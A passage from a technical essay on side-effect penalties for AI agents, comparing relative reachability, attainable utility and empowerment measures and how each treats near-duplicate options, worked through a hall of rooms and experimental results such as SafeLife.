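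Suppose 70% of people rank the workshop first, then the library, then the storeroom, and 30% rank the library first, then the storeroom, then the workshop. Everyone always picks the room they rank higher. The workshop wins 70% of its comparisons however many storerooms are in the list. The library wins 65% with one storeroom and 99% with a hundred, so adding storerooms moves it ahead of the workshop even though nobody's preferences have changed.

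Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people with different tastes. Descriptions that mentioned romance received the highest average reward in the original data, but those that mentioned art did after near-duplicates were added. When the researchers weighted each alternative by how distinctive it was, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards. They present this as an illustration and don't estimate how often duplicates cause problems in real data. Still, a designer who learns the weights from comparisons of states has to correct for duplicates in those comparisons too.

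The wording of the question also matters. People asked how bad it would be to lose storeroom c17 will probably say it hardly matters, since there are 99 others. If they are asked about losing every storeroom, they may say it matters a lot. A single number for c17 can't represent both answers.

### Weights from the similarities themselves

A designer can also calculate weights without asking anyone what the states are worth. For each state, add up its similarity to every state in the model, including itself, and take the reciprocal:

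w_s is proportional to 1 / (Σ over all states t of e^(−δ(s, t)))

The workshop resembles almost nothing else, so its sum is 1.005. Each storeroom's sum is 99.0. After scaling, the workshop and the library each have a weight of 0.332, and the hundred storerooms share a total weight of 0.337.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use this rule to combine test results for AI models, where several tests of the same skill would otherwise dominate the ranking. Their formula for turning distances into similarities is different, but the weights work the same way, so an isolated test and its exact copies share the weight of one test. When they added four copies of a test to a table of 354 model configurations, the models moved in the ranking by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under these weights. Copies with reworded descriptions moved them by 0.96 places.

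The unscaled weights in the hall sum to 3.0008, which Lin and Lin identify as Leinster and Cobbold's order-0 effective number. That number rose when the agent locked storerooms, so it would poorly measure the options left open. This is not a problem here if the designer calculates the weights once, from the full list of states, and keeps them fixed as the agent acts.

With these weights and ordinary reachability, the penalties are 0.332 for X, 0.303 for Y and 0.337 for Z. These are close to the earlier penalties from hand-chosen weights, and Y's is still too large.

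### Why the penalty needs both

| Penalty | X (workshop) | Y (90 storerooms) | Z (all 100 storerooms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | 0.010 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| With similarity-based reachability | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.980 |
| With similarity-based weights | 0.332 | 0.303 | 0.337 |
| With both | 0.332 | 0.003 | 0.337 |

Counting has two flaws in the hall. It treats every storeroom as irreplaceable, and it implies that people are a hundred times as likely to want a storeroom as a workshop. Similarity-based reachability corrects only the first flaw. The weights correct the second, but they still treat every storeroom as irreplaceable, because the weight of c17 doesn't depend on which other rooms are open.

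With both changes, locking the first 99 storerooms adds a total of 0.003 to the penalty, and locking the last one adds 0.333, whatever the order. If β is just high enough to stop the agent from taking X for 1 unit of task reward, the agent will lock ninety storerooms for any gain above 0.009 units. With either change alone, it would need a gain of about 0.9 units.

The penalty also has the structure that Nehring and Puppe's theory requires, at least in a deterministic setting without discounting. For every state, such as c17, and every degree of similarity, there is a goal of reaching something at least that similar to the state. Keeping more alternatives open can therefore never increase the penalty for a given loss.

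#### The drawer again

The two mistakes are easier to distinguish in the earlier example of a room with a vase and a drawer of confetti with 100 possible arrangements. Suppose two states that differ only in the confetti have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Breaking the vase then carries a penalty of 0.5 under every version. The penalty for sealing the drawer depends on how the model records the sealed drawer.

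| Penalty for sealing the drawer | 100 sealed arrangements recorded | One sealed state recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| With similarity-based reachability | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| With similarity-based weights | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| With both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first column, the open and sealed drawers have equally many copies, so the weights have no imbalance to correct. The agent loses 99 sealed arrangements that are no different from the one it keeps, and only similarity-based reachability accounts for this. In the second column, the open drawer has a hundred copies and the sealed drawer one. The agent does lose everything that involves an open drawer, and the only error is counting this loss a hundred times. A designer who tested one repair on only one version of the model could easily conclude that that repair was enough.

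#### Options that were already closed

Weights alone can also fail when most of the near-duplicates are unreachable from the start. Suppose someone locked 99 of the storerooms before the agent arrived, and the agent then locks the last one. That room has a hundredth of the storerooms' total weight, so with ordinary reachability the penalty is only 0.003, even though the building has no usable storeroom left.

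Lin and Lin had the same problem with missing test results. If a model has results for only one of several similar tests, that test carries only a fraction of the weight meant for the whole group. When only a quarter of the models with a result on the original test also had results on its copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places in the rankings with these weights, compared with 0.68 with equal weights. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the tests it had taken, reduced the average to 0.15.

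The side-effect penalty doesn't need that correction if it also uses similarity-based reachability. Each of the 99 locked storerooms is still a target, and the one open room earns 0.990 credit for reaching it. Locking that room removes the credit for all 100 targets, which gives a penalty of 0.333.

### How much the scale matters

The results so far depend on the distances of 0.01 and 10. The table shows the penalty with both changes when the designer multiplies every distance by the same factor.

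| Factor | Similarity of two storerooms | Similarity of two kinds | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.016 | 0.0009 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.00005 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.905 | almost 0 | 0.322 | 0.030 | 0.356 |
| 100 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 0.214 | 0.325 | 0.572 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.882 | 0.980 |

If the factor is too large, storerooms no longer register as similar and the penalty just counts options again. Y overtakes X when the similarity of two storerooms falls below 0.47, at a factor of about 75.

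A factor that is too small causes a different problem. At 0.1, the workshop has a similarity of 0.37 to each of the hundred storerooms. These similarities add up to 37, so the workshop's weight falls to about 1/38 of what an isolated state would get, even though it only slightly resembles each storeroom. Z's penalty is then 38 times X's. To prevent this, the similarity between kinds has to be well below 1 divided by the number of copies. Even at a similarity of 0.01, Z's penalty is twice X's.

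The hall is an easy case because rooms of different kinds are a thousand times as far apart as two storerooms. If two storerooms are instead 0.3 apart and rooms of different kinds 3 apart, the penalties are 0.094 for X, 0.187 for Y and 0.762 for Z, so locking ninety interchangeable rooms again gets a larger penalty than locking the only workshop. Rescaling the distances barely helps, since even the best factor, about 2, still leaves Y's penalty at 0.92 of X's.

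The designer also cannot safely leave the scale to an automatic rule. Lin and Lin set theirs to a quarter of the median distance between two tests, which is reasonable for a list of mostly different tests. In the hall, however, 4,950 of the 5,151 pairs of end states are pairs of storerooms, so the median distance is 0.01. Under their formula, two storerooms would have a similarity of 0.0003, and the workshop's weight would be 0.010, almost the same as under counting. The more near-duplicates the model contains, the more likely a rule based on typical distances is to treat them as distinct.

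### Weights that resist any number of copies

Even at the original scale, the reciprocal weights fail when there are enough storerooms. The similarity of 0.00005 between a workshop and a storeroom has a negligible effect with a hundred storerooms, but with 22,000 it halves the workshop's unscaled weight. With a million, Z's penalty is 47 times X's. Models that record many details can easily have that many near-duplicates.

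*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions that rule this out. Every item must have a positive weight, items in symmetrical positions must have equal weights, and near-duplicates must have nearly equal weights. Small changes in position must have only small effects on the weights. Adding a near-duplicate must have almost no effect on the weights of items more than some distance α away. The reciprocal weights violate this last condition because the similarity never reaches zero, so every new storeroom slightly reduces the workshop's weight.

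Their own weights meet the conditions for points in ordinary Euclidean space. Every location within a chosen radius of at least one item has one vote, which it divides equally among the items within that radius. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the approach to any distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. They want to stop a campaign from dominating a news feed by posting thousands of variants of one message. Their simplest version works as follows:

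1. Choose a threshold r and link every two states that are at most r apart.
2. Put two states in the same group if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other states.
3. Give each group an equal share of the weight and divide the share equally within the group.
4. Repeat this for every r between 0 and α, and average the results.

In the hall, with α = 1, thresholds below 0.01 leave all 102 end states in separate groups. Every higher threshold produces three groups. The workshop's weight is therefore 0.01/102 + 0.99/3, or 0.330, and the storerooms share 0.340. When these weights are combined with similarity-based reachability, the penalties are 0.330 for X, 0.003 for Y and 0.340 for Z. The workshop's weight would still be 0.330 with a million storerooms.

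Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If the hall starts with one room of each kind and someone adds storerooms within 0.01 of the first, the storerooms together can't receive more than 0.51 of the total weight, no matter how many are added. This limit is loose, since their actual share never exceeds 0.34.

These weights also do better in the harder case, where storerooms are 0.3 apart and different kinds 3 apart. With thresholds from 0 to 3, the penalties are 0.286 for X, 0.093 for Y and 0.378 for Z. The designer still has to choose α, and a value far above 3 would spoil the result, because at thresholds above 3 all the end states fall into one group and share its weight equally. The method also requires more computation, since it may need a new set of groups for every distinct distance in the model.

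#### Whether copies need equal weights

A stronger guarantee would be that a group of near-duplicates has almost exactly the total weight that a single member would have had. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with giving near-duplicates nearly equal weights. With one isolated state and a tight cluster of three others, the cluster should get half of the weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, the guarantee applies again inside the cluster, so the third state gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. This holds however close together the three states are, so states that are almost indistinguishable can get very different weights.

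They keep the equal treatment and give up the exact total, but the opposite choice seems better for a side-effect penalty. Suppose the designer puts the storerooms' entire third of the weight on c1. With similarity-based reachability, locking c1 alone adds a penalty of only 0.003, because c2 is nearly as good, and only locking the last storeroom adds a large one. Once reachability accounts for similarity, it hardly matters how the weight is divided within a kind, as long as the total is right.

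This weakens one objection to the weights that Procaccia and colleagues use. Each alternative's weight is the share of a background space that lies closer to it than to any other alternative. In their example, three alternatives sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-duplicate beside it, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to such uneven splits, but the pair's total matters more for this purpose, and at 0.42 it is close to the original 0.375.

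Their other objection is that the weights depend on which background space the designer chooses and where its edges lie. This objection is more serious here because a list of end states has no obvious background. The most convenient choice would be the list itself, but then every state is the closest one to itself, so each gets a weight of 1/|S| and the penalty for locking all the storerooms returns to 0.980.

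## Using reward functions in place of states

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible in most real environments. Turner and colleagues point out that with attainable utility, the agent has to learn only one value function for each reward function in the set, and the set can be small.

The designer then no longer has to specify directly how similar two states are, which was part of attainable utility's appeal for Turner. But every reward function gives some states similar rewards and others different ones, so how the designer samples reward functions still determines which states count as similar. The same is true of methods that sample goals or future tasks.

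### Independent and shared rewards

Suppose each of the 102 end states in the hall has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent collects the reward of whichever end state it settles in. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues use this rule in their work on power, where a choice of three end states is worth 3/4 and a choice of two is worth 2/3.

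With every door open, the best end state is worth 102/103 on average. X reduces this to 101/102, Y to 12/13 and Z to 2/3. In this example the agent loses options and never gains any, so the average fall in the best reward equals the attainable utility penalty, apart from a constant factor for discounting.

| How the rewards are drawn | X (workshop) | Y (90 storerooms) | Z (all 100 storerooms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
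| Independently for every end state | 0.0001 | 0.067 | 0.324 |
| One per kind, plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for each room | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| One per kind | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |

With independent rewards, the penalty for Y is about 700 times the penalty for X, compared with 90 times under relative reachability. X has a 1/102 chance of closing off the best end state, and when it does, the second-best is only 1/103 worse on average, so the expected loss is about 0.0001. Y leaves only twelve end states, and the best of twelve is often much worse than the best of 102.

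The penalty for losing an option does grow as options run out. It is 0.0001 for locking the first storeroom and 0.083 for locking the last one, if that leaves only the workshop and the library. Relative reachability would penalize both equally. But the growth depends only on how many end states remain. After Y, the penalty is 0.0064 for locking either the workshop or one of the ten remaining storerooms. Since n/(n + 1) rises with n, the average best reward ranks option sets exactly as the counting rule does.

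If all the storerooms share one reward, they act as a single option, and the penalties match those for three end states. Correlation between the rewards plays the role that similarity played in the earlier measures. The middle row shows that the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. But if some of the reward functions give all storerooms the same reward and the rest give every room an independent one, Y still gets a larger penalty than X unless the first group makes up at least 45% of the total.

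Sampling increases the difference. A reward function detects the loss of the workshop only if the workshop is its best end state. With independent rewards, five functions miss the loss 95% of the time and thirty miss it 74% of the time. With one reward per kind, five functions miss it 13% of the time and thirty almost never do.

Basing the rewards on features can correlate them. Suppose three features mark whether a room is a workshop, a library or a storeroom, and each reward function is a weighted sum of these features, with random weights between 0 and 1. Each function then gives all storerooms the same reward, and the penalties are those in the last row. If the features instead mark the name on each door, every room has its own feature and the rewards are independent again.

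Reward functions also capture whether an agent can stay in a state, which reachability leaves out. Turner and colleagues compare two small environments in which an agent can reach the same states. In one, it can stay in a certain state, and in the other, it has to leave that state after one step. An agent rewarded for being in that state can collect much more reward in the first environment. This advantage of reward functions doesn't depend on how similar the states are.

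### Random rewards in gridworlds

In the first experiments with attainable utility, in 2019, Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions for each trial. Each function gave every state of the board an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Every recorded arrangement of the board was therefore a distinct option, including arrangements that differed only in where the agent stood.

There were five environments, each with one side effect to avoid:

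- pushing a box into a corner
- bumping into a person who is walking back and forth
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The agent spent 4,000 episodes exploring at random and another 2,000 mostly following what it had learned. A hidden score added 1 for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect.

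The full version of attainable utility, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment, got the best outcome in all five tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the inaction baseline and the truncated difference, rather than to its use of states instead of random rewards. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and an absolute difference. Both methods gave every state a separate source of value, so the comparison doesn't show how either handles near-duplicates.

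A simpler, model-free version needed only five reward functions to keep the box out of the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that value functions are correlated. Otherwise, they argue, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before finding one that discouraged the side effect.

The correlation Turner and colleagues describe is that an action which lowers the best attainable reward under one function tends to lower it under others. This can hold even when similar states don't have similar rewards under the same function, which is the correlation the table above concerns. With independent rewards in the hall, Y lowers the best attainable reward under 88% of reward functions and X under only 1%, so a small sample of reward functions is good at detecting actions that close off many states but poor at detecting the loss of a single distinctive one.

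### A learned reward in SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and judged that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility there. The agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window and can move, do nothing, or create or destroy neighbouring cells. It earns reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green patterns already on the board, so any damage to them is a side effect.

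SafeLife has billions of states, and independent rewards are hopeless at that size. Knowing the reward of one screen would tell the agent nothing about the next, and Turner and colleagues expected that learning the value functions would take an extreme number of samples. They used a learned reward instead:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learned to compress each screen into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
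3. For a million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, it learned the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

A second version skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The table gives side effects and reward relative to an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

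| Task | Side effects, learned reward | Side effects, random sum of pixels | Task reward, learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells, easy version | 28% | higher than with the learned reward | higher |
| Removing cells | about 75% | about 100% | about the same |
| Growing cells among more green patterns | 63% | slightly higher than with the learned reward | lower |
| Growing cells while others appear at random | 39% | 52% | 111% |

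These results are averages over several sets of eight randomly generated boards, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same boards used for training. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects more in two of the three tasks without random cells, and about as much in the third. Agents trained with this penalty earned less reward in all three tasks, and usually earned none when there were random cells.

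Two situations are the same option if the encoder gives them the same number. A small change to the screen will usually change the number only slightly, so near-duplicates probably have similar rewards. Turner and colleagues used encoder-based rewards so that the agent could learn the values at all, but this also moves attainable utility away from counting. Any network that has to generalise across billions of states must treat some of them as similar.

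A single number cannot represent several kinds of option separately, though. Suppose an encoder gave the workshop a reward of 0.9, the library 0.6 and the storerooms about 0.3. The penalty for locking the workshop would be 0.3, but there would be no penalty for locking the library and every storeroom, because the best available reward would still be 0.9.

Adding auxiliary reward functions should fix this, and it did reduce side effects in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, however, sets of four or eight did worse than a single one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. Encodings with more dimensions also tended to go with more side effects, apparently because those rewards were harder to learn. They suspect that one reward is enough because destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most reward functions. They didn't establish what the learned values represented, and called for work on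 interpreting them.

#### How SafeLife scores damage

The score would not show whether a penalty protects different kinds of pattern. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) explains how the score is calculated. After the episode, the simulation runs for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds a green cell. A second simulation does the same for a world without the agent. The score is the least work needed to turn one pattern of green cells into the other, where moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5) units of work. A shift of one square counts as about 0.2, and no shift counts as more than 1.

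This scoring handles position sensibly, since a pattern that has moved slightly counts as mostly intact. But it gives every green cell the same weight. Turner and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that disturbing a pattern adds 4 to the score. By that rule, destroying nine of ten identical patterns adds 36, while destroying the only pattern of another kind adds 4. An agent with a similarity-weighted penalty could protect the unique pattern, sacrifice some of the copies, and score worse than an agent that did the opposite.

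The score can also penalise growth. Burden and colleagues divide it by the original number of green cells, so an agent that wipes out every green cell scores 1, while one that causes many new green cells to appear can score more than 1. They think whether this is right depends on what the cells stand for.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues used random tasks instead of random rewards in their 2020 experiments. Each task is to reach one exact state, so a distinct option is a distinct state, as in relative reachability.

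The agent estimated its future-task reward from a sample of ten tasks. This sample will usually leave out the workshop, but the algorithm draws new tasks at each step, so the omissions average out over a long run. In the gridworld experiments with attainable utility, by contrast, the agent kept the same reward functions for the whole trial. Redrawing the tasks removes the noise in the estimate but leaves the weights equal, so X still gets about a ninetieth of the penalty for Y.

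The experiments included the sushi, vase and box environments and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban versions, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions they can't be recovered from. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, so a penalty for making the starting state unreachable doesn't help. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

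| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the sushi environment, the exact agent took the dish off the belt in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. The network version interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

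The network's results are weaker, but its treatment of near-duplicates is interesting. It represents each state with five numbers and combines two states' numbers to estimate how reachable one is from the other. Goals with similar numbers get similar estimates, so the network may rate a locked storeroom as reachable because the one next door is open. That would accidentally resemble similarity-based reachability, but it counts as an error in training, and a more accurate network would show less of it.

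The equal weights also get slightly worse. The network trains on goals drawn from a buffer of 100 states that the agent has visited, and new states replace old ones at random. An agent that wanders through the hall will enter a storeroom 98% of the time, so the buffer will contain few states from the workshop, and perhaps none.

Krakovna and colleagues defend using single states as goals because more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. If the agent leaves two vases intact, it can also do a task that involves both. The argument works when a task needs several things together, but not when any one of several storerooms would do.

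A simple alternative from robot planning is to sample goals that are regions. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot carries out a sequence of tasks, such as moving block A to the red region and then block B to the blue region. A short-sighted planner finishes the first task by putting another block, F, in the blue region, and later has to move it out of the way. A planner that considers the expected cost of future tasks puts F in the white region instead, at a slightly higher initial cost. Every position within a region satisfies the task equally well, so near-duplicate positions don't become separate goals. The tests measured the total cost of the tasks in 32 block-moving environments, with 100 sequences of ten tasks in each, and did not include a side-effect penalty over individual positions.

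### Keeping another agent's choices open

All the penalties so far protect the agent's own options. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead rewarded a helper for how much choice another agent, the leader, has. They tried three measures of choice. Discrete choice counts the states the leader can reach, and the other two measures use entropy, or unpredictability. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps if it follows its usual policy. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which takes far less computation. It assumes that no two actions lead to the same state, so each action is a distinct option.

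Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger environments. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader had already learned to forage with a partner, and the helper learned from scratch, rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice. The helper became almost as useful as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from adversaries, which caught the leader less often than when the helpers had the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice reward worked better in tag because the helpers received it at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when an adversary caught the leader.

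These results support using choice as a stand-in for the leader's reward in those games. In the foraging game, the leader averaged 55% of its maximum immediate choice and 94% of its maximum reward with a cooperative partner, but only 19% of the choice and 4% of the reward with a partner that acted at random. However, an agent that can move in several directions in these games usually has several useful things to do. Neither game involves a trade-off between a large group of interchangeable options and a single distinctive one.

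A third environment comes closer. A helper hands out three types of resource to two consumers, each of which wants only two of the types. When the helper handed out resources at random, consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34% of attempts. When it was rewarded for giving them more choices, they failed in 7% to 8% of attempts, depending on the measure. A helper trained on the consumers' own rewards did about as well. Each consumer can hold only one unit of each type, so a second unit of the same resource never adds an option for the helper to count.

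Entropic choice has a further problem that discrete choice avoids. It depends on what the leader is likely to do, so a leader with a strong preference appears to have little choice. Suppose the leader in the hall picks the workshop 90% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 101 rooms. The entropy is 1.1 bits. If the helper locks the workshop and the leader then chooses evenly among the rest, the entropy rises to 6.7 bits. The increase is this large because the hall has a hundred near-duplicate storerooms. A helper rewarded for entropy would therefore lock the room the leader strongly prefers.

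Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared their method with Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier approach by Du and others. They tested horizons from one to twelve steps. The earlier approach opened the leader's door only with horizons of two to five steps and stayed out of the leader's way in the corridor only with horizons of one or two, so only a two-step horizon worked in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the approximation used in practice mixes the helper's empowerment with the leader's.

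### Recent work on empowerment and human power

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from toy helpers towards assistants that write code and act for several people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without trying to infer what the programmer wants. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and leave the real decisions to the person. The method builds training data from human-written text by finding the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop.

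This method counts each distinct string of text as a separate option, so it can treat a choice between near-duplicates as a real decision. Suppose a programmer is about to name a variable and ten names are equally likely. No name has a probability above 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.3 the assistant stops and leaves the choice to the programmer. If the next step is a choice between two very different algorithms, each with a probability of 0.5, the assistant picks one itself. Adding up the probabilities of passages that do the same thing would keep near-duplicates from counting as separate options, but someone would first have to decide which passages those are.

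*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* measures human power by the goals a person can achieve. This follows the capability approach to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. The paper uses possible goals because people's actual goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour. The result depends heavily on which goals count as possible.

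The hall example shows how heavily a person's loss of power depends on the list of possible goals. For three such lists, the table gives the power, in bits, that the person would lose if the agent took each action.

| Possible goals | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a workshop, a library or a storeroom | 0.585 | 0 | 0.585 |
| Reach one particular end state | 0.014 | 3.09 | 5.67 |
| Reach any member of a given set, for every possible set | almost 0 | 0.0004 | 0.415 |

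Ordinary empowerment also gives the second row, because in a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The penalty for Y is more than 200 times the penalty for X.

The third row is the most surprising, because it seems to make the fewest assumptions. It follows from taking literally the aim of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which is to cover any condition a person might want. Almost every set that contains the workshop also contains some storeroom, so after X the person can still achieve every goal except "reach the workshop and nothing else". Y removes about 10²⁷ goals. Including every set gives the storerooms more influence than counting does, because each extra storeroom doubles the number of sets. The first row works only because someone has chosen three goals that match the three kinds.

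As its title indicates, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about cases in which helping one person leaves someone else with less power. Counting near-duplicates as separate options would complicate these cases, because an assistant would then accept locking one person out of the only workshop in exchange for giving another person two more storerooms.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) modifies attainable utility by allowing any scoring function in place of the value functions, so a designer could include scores that give near-duplicate outcomes the same value. It also adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent acts, using conformal methods, which tune a threshold from past results to keep the long-run rate of errors below a chosen limit. Earlier work lacked such a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur. But adjusting β, through calibration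 or otherwise, cannot correct the order of the penalties for X and Y. If the scores track the number of options, the agent can meet its limit only by becoming more cautious about everything.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a counting penalty with a similarity-weighted one. Krakovna and colleagues did not test their similarity-based reachability. SafeLife comes closest, but the learned encoding and the random sum of pixels both give similar screens somewhat similar values, and there was no version with independent rewards for comparison.

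A direct test would suffice in the box gridworld with the added panel of lights whose cable the safe push cuts. With enough light patterns, relative reachability should favor pushing the box into the corner, while a penalty that treats all the patterns as alike should still favor the safe push. The hidden score would have to depend on the box's position and not on the lights, or it would repeat the mistake the test is meant to detect.

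## What a diversity-based penalty still gets wrong

A similarity-weighted penalty could pass the test with the panel of lights and still protect the wrong options. Even if the agent perceives every state correctly and the distance scale suits the environment, the diversity of a set of options doesn't show whether they are worth having, how long they will last or who would miss them.

### Disasters are diverse too

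This example adds one more end state to the hall, "house burnt down", at a distance of 10 from every room. Before leaving the hall, the agent can also install sprinklers, which make a fire impossible and change nothing else. The table compares relative reachability with the version that uses similarity in both the weights and the reachability.

| Action | Relative reachability | With similarity in both |
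| --- | --- | --- |
| X (locks the workshop) | 1/103 = 0.0097 | 0.249 |
| Y (locks 90 storerooms) | 0.874 | 0.002 |
| Z (locks all 100 storerooms) | 0.971 | 0.253 |
| Installing sprinklers | 1/103 = 0.0097 | 0.249 |

A burnt house is unlike everything else, so the similarity-based weights give it about a quarter of the total, as much as the workshop.

Both penalties penalize installing sprinklers exactly as much as locking the workshop, so this fault is not new to the diversity measure, even though it raises the sprinklers' penalty from 1/103 to 1/4. Under either penalty, a β that stops the agent from locking the workshop for 1 unit of reward also stops it from installing sprinklers for 1 unit. The penalties differ in how they treat near-duplicates. Counting penalizes Y 90 times as much as the sprinklers, while the diversity measure penalizes the sprinklers about 110 times as much as Y.

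Counting also gives a penalty of 1/103 only because the model has a single burnt state. If it had a thousand, one for each pattern of ashes, and the agent could bring about any of them, the counting penalty for the sprinklers would be 0.907, while the diversity penalty would still be about 1/4.

The diversity measure works less well when the possible disasters have little in common, like burnt, flooded and collapsed houses. With seven such disasters in the model, the three useful kinds of room share only 3/10 of the weight, and the penalty for an action that rules out all seven disasters is seven times the penalty for locking the workshop.

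The penalty still discourages arson, because burning down the house makes every room unreachable and incurs a penalty of about 0.75. But it also penalizes prevention and rescue. Suppose the house would have burnt down if the agent had done nothing, and the agent saves it and installs sprinklers. With an inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.249 for making the burnt house unreachable. Using an absolute difference would also count the rescued rooms and raise the penalty to nearly 1.

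A designer can test for this fault by adding a state that nobody would choose and an action whose only effect is to make that state unreachable. The penalty for that action should be close to zero.

#### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen objected to counting on similar grounds. Foster adapts Sen's 1990 example, in which one set contains three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another contains three that are bad, awful and dismal. Counting ranks the two sets equally, and so does any measure based only on the distances between options, provided those distances are the same in both sets.

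Sen also compared someone who has to walk home normally, and would have done so anyway, with someone who has to hop home on one leg. He thought the first person was freer. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, replies that they are equally unfree because neither has any choice, and that Sen's example is about acting voluntarily, not freedom. Cote may be right about the word "freedom", but a side-effect penalty is supposed to protect what people will want, so it should count being forced to hop as worse than being forced to walk.

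Sen also criticized monotonicity, the axiom that a second option always adds freedom, but Gekker notes that most later work kept some form of it. That seems reasonable for ranking how much choice a set offers, but a person choosing between sets may not want the larger one.

#### Counting only what someone might choose

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, responded by considering the preferences a reasonable person might have. Under the rule Cote discusses, an option counts only if at least one of those preferences ranks it first in the set. No reasonable person would rank the burnt house first while the rooms are open, so it doesn't count, and ruling it out adds no penalty.

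Cote points out a flaw in this rule. Suppose the storerooms count as one kind, so the hall offers three options that someone might rank first. The building then gains a new room that every reasonable person prefers to all the others. Only the new room now ranks first, so the count falls from three to one, although nobody has lost anything. A penalty based on this count would be zero for locking the new room, because locking it would raise the count back to three.

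The rule goes wrong because it makes an option's status depend on what else is available. Cote replaces it with a threshold that is the same for every set of options, based on how people hold one another responsible. Avoiding a broken arm excuses a white lie but not murder, while someone whose only alternative was a free holiday in New Zealand has no excuse for any wrong. An option passes if, like the holiday, it is good enough that avoiding it never excuses a wrong. The burnt house fails, since most people would forgive a small wrong that prevented a fire.

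Cote then ranks sets by the diversity of the options that pass, and uses the diversity of the whole set only to break ties. The nearest equivalent in a penalty is to give every failing state a weight of zero and rescale the other weights. Installing sprinklers then incurs no penalty, and the penalty for locking the workshop returns to 0.332. Weighting each state by the chance that someone will later request it would have much the same effect, because hardly anyone will ask for a burnt house.

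A terrible state can closely resemble a good one, so if the penalty gives credit for reaching similar states, the designer has to change the weights and also make sure that failing states earn no credit. Suppose the agent locks every safe storeroom and leaves open one that is full of poisonous gas. If the distances mostly reflect shelves and floor space, the gas-filled room may earn a credit of 0.990 towards each of the safe ones.

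#### How much the designer has to know

A pass mark requires far less information than a full account of what people value. The 103 end states take 103 yes-or-no answers, or four if one answer covers all the storerooms. Nobody has to say whether a workshop is better than a library, or by how much.

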